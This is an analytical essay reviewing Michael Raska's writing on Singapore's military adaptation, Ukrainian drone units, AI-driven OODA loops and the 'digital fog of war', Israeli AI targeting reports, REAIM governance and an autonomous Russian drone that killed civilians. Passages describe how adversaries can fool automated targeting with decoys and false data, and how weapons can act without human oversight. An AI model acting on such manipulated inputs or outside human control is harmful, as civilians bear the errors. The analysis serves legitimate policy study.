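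Still, speed can change what a force can attempt. A helicopter crew that cuts its planning time from two hours to 20 minutes may be able to go after a target that will move in an hour. Raska's warning is also somewhat at odds with his finding that small states change mainly by evolution. For a country short of soldiers, doing familiar tasks faster and with fewer people may be a sensible goal. The danger is greatest when the familiar task no longer works, as when an army speeds up its planning for tank attacks that cheap drones can now defeat.

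### Lessons from Ukraine's drone units

Raska's clearest example of an organisation that does change comes from Ukraine. *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (Raska, 2025) describes two drone units, the Nemesis Regiment and Magyar's Birds, that recruit gamers, software developers and other civilians with technical skills. Their crews modify payloads and software themselves, adjust tactics daily and use each mission as an experiment. A supply service nicknamed "Amazon for the Front" delivers batteries and spare parts within hours. A "drone league table" ranks the teams by results, and the best teams get priority for supplies.

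Raska writes that Nemesis has reportedly destroyed over 1,000 targets and damaged 5,500 more in more than 11,000 sorties. That averages one target destroyed for roughly every eleven sorties, and one destroyed or damaged for every 1.7. The targets hit include over 2,000 artillery systems and about 105 tanks. Since Nemesis destroyed only a little over 1,000 targets of all kinds, at least about half of those artillery systems must have been damaged rather than destroyed. An army can often repair a damaged gun, and if a drone hits it again, it may be counted twice.

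The league table gives units a reason to overcount, because a higher score brings more supplies. Drone video makes it hard to invent a strike, but it may not show whether a gun hidden by smoke is beyond repair, or which of two units hit it first. Scores can also distort what units choose to do. A commander may need a unit to watch a quiet road all night, but this earns few points if the table rewards destroyed vehicles.

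Even if the scores were accurate, we could not tell from them how much of the success comes from creativity. Raska says that the commander of Magyar's Birds, Robert Brovdi, leads less than two per cent of Ukraine's forces but accounts for over a third of confirmed Russian casualties in recent months. Part of the reason may be that successful teams get more drones, which help them score more and earn still more drones. The comparison is also between units that specialise in killing and a whole army, which includes cooks, mechanics and infantry holding trenches. The figures are good evidence that these units are very effective, but much weaker evidence that other units would do as well if they copied the culture without the supplies.

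Raska draws too sharp a contrast between Ukraine's creativity and Russia's reliance on mass production. Russia did use large numbers of fibre-optic drones to attack supply hubs far behind the front. These drones receive commands through a thin cable, so jamming radio signals cannot stop them. But by his own account, Russia's first fibre-optic drone, the KVN, came from Ushkuynik, a technology accelerator run by volunteers, which sounds like the kind of innovation he admires in Ukraine. Russia's advantage may have been that it could find a good idea outside the official system and then mass-produce it. A small state would also need a way to get such weapons in bulk, even if only by buying them from abroad.

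Raska doesn't want Singapore to copy either country wholesale. He proposes specialised drone units, or "innovation battalions", run more like start-ups than infantry. Engineers, software developers and intelligence specialists would work beside combat operators and quickly revise hardware, software and tactics. He also wants ordinary platoons to have drones, jamming tools and sensor kits that they can adapt. To support this, he asks commanders to accept more risk and the SAF to work more closely with start-ups and universities. He wants the defence ecosystem to invest in riskier technology and let frontline units test prototypes.

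Wartime improvisation is hard to reproduce in peacetime because the enemy supplies much of the feedback. A Ukrainian crew learns within hours that the Russians have found a way to jam its drone, while a Singaporean crew learns only what an exercise opponent thinks to try. A league table based on exercises would also reward units for beating the umpire's rules. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article about how armed forces buy AI, therefore treats Ukraine as a distinct wartime system rather than adding it to the three procurement models it compares.

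Some of Ukraine's methods should be easier to copy. A peacetime army can deliver spare parts quickly, let crews modify their equipment and put programmers in the same room as operators. Singapore has an advantage because conscription and reserve duty already bring software developers into the armed forces. It could also make exercises more instructive by giving the opposing side real freedom and rewarding it for defeating the drone units' methods. Tolerance of failure is the hardest thing to copy. In Ukraine, caution can lead to more deaths than a failed experiment, but a peacetime commander will have to explain to the parents if an experiment injures a conscript.

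### What Singapore has done since

Some of the changes had begun before Raska's commentary appeared in August 2025. From that July, every new recruit was to learn to operate and counter drones. The SAF had also set up a Drone Acceleration and Rapid Equipping group to move commercial drones into service faster, which Raska welcomed as a possible step in the right direction.

The SAF has since experimented on a larger scale. Yong (2026) reports in *SAF to develop "high-low" mix of capabilities* that the force used more than 200 advanced systems in 17 field trials at Exercise Wallaby 2025. These included a swarm of over 50 drones flying surveillance missions, the first at the exercise. Raska's article probably did not cause this, since large exercises take months to plan.

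In February 2026 the defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, announced a "high-low" mix that will add cheap commercial systems, such as drones for maritime security, to expensive conventional ones. This partly addresses Raska's concern about queues, because a navy can buy a commercial drone without waiting years for an arms manufacturer. Most of the major purchases Yong describes are still conventional platforms, including three maritime surveillance aircraft and a new infantry fighting vehicle due in 2028.

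The navy's new Victory-class ships come closest to what Raska wants. He had urged the navy to develop new operational concepts around drones instead of adding them to existing doctrine. The ships were designed from the start both to fight as modern frigates and to serve as a "mothership" for drones in the air, on the surface and underwater. The navy launched the first of six in October 2025, so it has had little time to show whether it will use them differently from ordinary frigates.

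None of these measures creates an innovation battalion. Drone lessons teach every recruit a useful skill, but they don't allow a platoon to rewrite its software or abandon a tactic its manual requires. The ministry's leaders seem to accept much of Raska's diagnosis. In November 2026, according to CNA's *Defence technology* (2026), Chan cited AI and robotics as technologies advancing faster than militaries can adapt, and said Singapore must not simply wait to see how warfare evolves. As Rosen's theory predicts, whether platoons adopt that attitude will depend partly on promotions. A captain who spends three years on drone experiments, many of which fail, needs as good a chance of becoming a major as one who runs a conventional company well.

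## What limits does Raska see in AI-enabled warfare?

Raska thinks AI can speed up military decisions much more easily than it can improve commanders' understanding of what is happening. A force that misreads a situation gains nothing by acting on its mistake sooner. He argues this most fully in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025), an April policy note for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), whose expert advisory group he served on.

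### Boyd's loop in three stages

The OODA loop is John Boyd's model of how people make decisions in conflict: observe, orient, decide, act. Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown fighters in Korea, based it on dogfights. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out, then looks again. A pilot who completes this cycle faster than the opponent forces them to keep reacting to a situation that has already changed.

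Boyd put orientation at the centre of the model, although speed is its best-known part. Culture, training and experience shape how people interpret what they see, which in turn affects what they look for next and which choices occur to them. Raska's example is the air war over Vietnam, where the American Sparrow missile had a success rate below 12 per cent. The US Navy set up its Top Gun programme in 1969 to give pilots realistic combat practice, and he says their performance improved dramatically.

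Raska divides the loop's development into three stages:

| Phase | Human-driven (past) | Technology-augmented (present) | AI-driven (future) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | People's own eyes and basic sensors | Live data from satellites, drones and radar | Sensors that predict what the enemy will do |
| Orient | Personal training and experience | AI helps to combine sources and find patterns | Machine learning constantly revises its own picture of the enemy |
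| Decide | Intuition, doctrine and rules of engagement | Software suggests options, with some automation when time is short | Systems choose, with limited human oversight |
| Act | Manual, at the pace of human reactions and the chain of command | Semi-automated, over fast networks | Machines instruct machines, under rules that people set in advance |

Raska calls the last stage the Super-OODA loop, in which AI runs most of the decision cycle faster than people can react. "Super" refers to the change in structure and is not meant as praise.

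Suppose an enemy fires a missile at a city. In the human-driven stage, an operator notices a trace on a radar screen, judges whether it is a missile or an airliner, and telephones an officer, who orders a crew to fire. In the technology-augmented stage, software combines satellite and radar data, calculates where the missile will land and recommends an interceptor. The officer approves the shot or, for attacks that leave only seconds to respond, sets the battery in advance to fire automatically. In the AI-driven stage, the system predicts the launch from signs of preparation, separates decoys from real missiles, assigns the missiles to several batteries and fires. People make their decision weeks earlier, when they approve the rules.

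Automation has not followed the order of Raska's stages. According to *Responsible by Design* (2025), the final report of GC REAIM, more than 40 states have deployed naval weapons since the 1980s that can detect and destroy incoming missiles on their own. Navies thus automated deciding and acting long before machine learning could help much with orienting. They could do this because the data needed little interpretation, as an object flying fast and straight at a warship is very probably a missile. Raska's stages therefore describe tasks better than periods, since a task can be automated early if the meaning of its data is obvious. Automation is most dangerous when that meaning is unclear.

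### The digital fog of war

Raska worries most that armed forces will hand orientation to opaque software trained on past data. He expects such systems to work well in controlled conditions and to fail when an enemy does something new. He calls the resulting uncertainty the "digital fog of war", which automated information systems create through their volume, speed and opacity. Unlike commanders in the traditional fog of war, who know too little, commanders in the digital version have plenty of information but must act before they can check where it came from or why a system drew a conclusion from it. Raska fears that an automated force could push itself into the spiral of doubt and confusion that Boyd wanted to create in the enemy.

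Raska had already used the phrase in the title of a newspaper article, *Israel-Hamas Conflict Risks Getting Lost in the Digital Fog of War* (Raska, 2023). The argument about orientation is older, and he credits it to James Johnson and others. In a 2023 article on automating the OODA loop, Johnson, who also advised the Commission, defended the human role in command. Raska's main contribution is to connect that argument to his theory of an AI-driven revolution in military affairs and to name the danger.

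The name covers several problems that need different remedies. Better filters reduce the volume of information and a compulsory pause gives people time to think, but neither shows an officer why a model has marked a particular house as a target.

### How a system gets it wrong

False data is the simplest cause of error. An enemy can launch cheap decoys that look like warheads on radar, so that the defending system uses up interceptors it needs for the real missiles. A human crew could make the same mistake, but an automated network might repeat it at every battery before anyone noticed. Raska adds that feeding a system false information could also provoke unintended escalation, for example by making an attack seem to come from a country that has fired nothing.

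Old assumptions can mislead an army even without enemy deception. An AI defence expert in Singapore told Raska in 2023 that "we task our systems based on what we have already analysed". An army that looks only where it has looked before will tend to confirm what it already believes.

The American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how deadly this can be. In *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), the legal scholar Luke Moffett writes that it killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that targeting data still listed the school as part of a neighbouring military compound, although the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed the outdated data rather than the technology, which is only a partial defence. Moffett reports that the American Maven system helps generate over 1,000 targets a day, and the more targets staff have to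 approve, the less time they have to check each one. Still, people had left the entry uncorrected for years, so a slower process might have missed the error too.

A system that doesn't explain its outputs makes such errors harder to catch. An officer who gets a target without reasons has to either trust the system or repeat the analysis, which uses up the time the system saved. Under pressure, many will trust it. GC REAIM calls this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence or the law points the other way. The Commission also warns that commanders who rely on AI to weigh civilian harm against military advantage may lose the ability to do it themselves.

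Even a correct warning can lead to escalation. In the RSIS commentary *AI and Military Decision-Making*, Phua (2026) describes how a government may detect unusual military activity and move its own forces as a precaution before it knows what the activity means. The other side may mistake this for preparations for an attack and respond in kind. AI shortens the time it takes to get the warning, but leaders still need time to judge intentions and consult allies. In 1983 Soviet warning systems indicated a possible missile attack, but the Soviet Union did not automatically retaliate. Phua says this does not show that AI will cause similar crises. But his argument goes further than Raska's in one respect, because the danger he describes would remain even if the AI were accurate and fully transparent.

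Some argue that handing over decisions could also prevent war. In the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, Ved Shinde recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who was one of the commissioners. Horowitz imagined the Cuban missile crisis with American ships that would automatically fire on any Soviet vessel crossing the blockade. If Moscow had believed that nobody could intervene, it would have known that crossing meant war. But Moscow might have taken the threat for a bluff, and the same lack of human control that was meant to deter it would have left neither side able to stop an accidental shot.

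### Two papers, three months apart

Raska sounded considerably more hopeful in January 2025. In *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (Raska, 2025), he asked whether AI could be the key to "decision dominance" and wrote that Super-OODA loops offered "unparalleled speed and precision". He counted orientation among the steps that machine learning would improve. He discussed decoys, mistaken attacks on civilians and unclear responsibility mostly as ethical challenges that came with a military advantage.

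By April, Raska doubted the military advantage of AI, since a system that misreads the battle will fight badly as well as unethically. In January he had predicted that uncrewed aircraft would manoeuvre faster than adversaries could respond. In April he repeated the sentence almost word for word, but wrote that they would "ideally" do so. He also called the Super-OODA loop "largely academic and theoretical" at this stage.

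The difference may be partly due to audience, as the January paper was a short commentary for general readers and the April note advised a commission on responsible AI. But in both papers Raska expects highly autonomous decision cycles to develop over the next two decades, and in April he still saw "profound" advantages in them. The April note is probably the better guide to his considered view because it is longer and explains how those advantages could disappear.

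### The evidence from Israel

Much of Raska's evidence comes from Israel. He published *The Myth of a Technology Shield* (Raska, 2023) four days after Hamas attacked the country on 7 October 2023. He wrote that Israeli leaders had assumed Hamas could not get past their intelligence networks, border sensors and fortified fence. Hamas fired thousands of rockets, sent ground units through the fence and used cheap drones to destroy Merkava tanks. It had adapted to the technology that Israel's reverse asymmetry relied on. Raska concluded that superior technology does not reliably deter weaker opponents, and urged Singapore to keep testing its own assumptions.

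Raska made his diagnosis four days after the attack, too soon to know why Israel's defences had failed. *The Limits on Technological Superiority*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, supports him and calls the overreliance on technology "flawed and even perilous". *The IDF's Cult of Technology*, in American Affairs, sets out two possible explanations, weaknesses in the systems and poor decisions by particular officials. If officials were at fault, the attack complicates Raska's later argument for keeping humans in charge of interpretation, because humans interpreted the situation and got it badly wrong. Keeping them in charge is not enough if nobody can persuade them that their understanding is out of date.

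Israeli technology did much better on 13 April 2024. Raska (2024) writes in *Israeli Forces Display Power of AI, but it is a Double-edged Sword* that Israel and its partners intercepted over 300 drones and missiles from Iran. He credits the AI algorithms that track targets and allocate interceptors in Israel's Arrow, David's Sling and Iron Dome systems. How much the AI contributed is hard to tell, since American, British, French and Jordanian air forces also took part. The defenders also had more time than they would against hypersonic missiles, because drones need hours to fly from Iran to Israel. But the episode shows automation working where Boyd's orientation phase is easy, since few people would mistake hundreds of incoming drones and missiles for anything else.

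Deciding whether someone in Gaza is a fighter is much harder. The same commentary discusses reports by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call that the IDF used an AI system called Lavender to identify people for bombing with minimal human oversight. Moffett writes that Lavender reportedly produced a database of about 37,000 potential targets. The IDF denied the claims and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. Raska does not decide which account is right, but treats the dispute as evidence of how hard it is to hold anyone accountable for a secret system.

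Other analysts doubt that Israeli targeting systems can do as much as reports claim. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia considers Habsora, or "Gospel", a different system that reportedly recommends locations to attack. To do this, it would have to take in many kinds of data, weigh the reliability of each item, build a target profile and estimate civilian casualties. Sylvia thinks that would put it far ahead of any comparable military system, and that commanders would be unlikely to trust it. He argues it is more likely that software points out patterns and people create the targets.

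Sylvia had no inside knowledge of Habsora and inferred this from how armed forces usually behave. He expects commanders to want several human checks, whereas the reports on Lavender allege that such checks were minimal. His doubts are a good reason not to assume that a machine made the decisions, though they don't refute those reports. Sylvia concludes that human operators knowingly approved every Israeli strike. If so, talk of a digital fog could even help commanders avoid blame for choices they fully understood.

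### Four recommendations

Raska's policy note ends with four recommendations. Military colleges should teach officers how AI works and how to question its outputs. Governments should define who is responsible in every phase of the loop and make sure commanders can override the system. Developers should protect systems against manipulation through adversarial testing and checks on data. International norms should cover the systems that help commanders decide, as well as autonomous weapons.

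Raska's last recommendation is the most important because its broader scope would include systems like Lavender. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not cover such a system if a person approved each strike, however briefly.

The other recommendations are sensible but too general to apply. Raska doesn't say how much testing is enough or which officer should answer for which error. The demand for an override also conflicts with his forecast, because nobody can overrule a decision a machine carries out in milliseconds. Responsibility for such systems would have to fall on whoever approved the firing rules. A ministry could also require a person to recheck any target entry above a certain age, which might have caught the mistake at Minab.

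Phua suggests that leaders ask four questions before acting on an AI-enabled warning: whether the response is visible to others, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their options before they understand what is happening. Sending a fleet towards a disputed strait therefore calls for more confidence in the warning than putting a missile crew on alert inside its base, which passes easily. These questions suit a crisis between states better than a bombing campaign, where a strike can never be reversed.

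The Commission's final report covers similar ground to all four recommendations. GC REAIM calls for continuous training, rigorous testing and human responsibility for all critical decisions. It lists vulnerability to outside manipulation among the common weaknesses of machine learning. Its highest priorities for governance include command systems, intelligence and cyber operations as well as weapons, which is close to Raska's wider scope. The report cites his note once, on the new challenges that arise when complex AI is used in unpredictable military operations. These similarities and the citation are weak evidence of his personal influence, since he was one of about 30 expert advisers, many of whom shared these concerns. The Commission was more concrete than Raska in asking for a legally binding agreement that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

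Governments were less receptive. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the Commission's report with the document from a February 2026 summit in Spain. States adopted two of the Commission's five core recommendations, on respecting law and ethics and on national policies to guarantee human responsibility, but left out the nuclear agreement. In the summit document, which the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, they merely "take note" of the Commission's report. Only 40 of the 85 attending states endorsed the non-binding document, and the United States and China did not. The Commission could not press the matter because it had ended its work in September 2025, according to HCSS, the Dutch think tank that ran its secretariat.

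### The forecast meets the war in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukraine considers these the first civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous AI targeting. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation that revealed the case, explains how the drone is thought to work. An operator programs it to fly to a site such as a petrol station, and as it approaches, it selects the final target itself, such as propane tanks its software has been trained to recognise.

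The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and investigators, who are not neutral, but it is fairly specific. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the about six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, with terrain images for navigation and code that they say showed which kinds of target to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Ruberry notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) that the computer is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets.

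Raska had expected autonomous decisions of this kind to develop over two decades, but they appeared in combat about 18 months after his January paper, so his timetable was much too slow for this narrow form of autonomy. Ukraine is also testing AI in Russian-occupied Crimea that selects its own targets.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is a long way from a Super-OODA loop. People did most of the orienting when they chose the site and trained the software to look for fuel containers. The drone did not learn about its enemy or exchange information with a network, and it did not need to act faster than an opponent because its target, a petrol station, was stationary. Its main advantage was probably that it could keep going without a radio link that Ukrainian forces could jam. Raska had imagined sophisticated aircraft cooperating across a network, but this drone, one of the first autonomous weapons to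 kill civilians in this war, operated alone with a computer worth a few hundred dollars.

The deaths also don't fit well with his account of how such systems fail. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone crashed into a wall on its way to the petrol station, so the immediate cause seems to have been poor navigation. There is no sign that an opaque system misread the battle. Moffett argues that treating all fuel containers as targets is probably a war crime, but if so, the people who programmed the drone chose those targets.

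El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without human involvement, while some experts consider them safer. They could be safer if they recognised civilians and held fire more reliably than soldiers do, but the Commission found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. Raska's demand for a human override would at least rule out drones like the one in this attack, which has no antenna and so cannot be called back.
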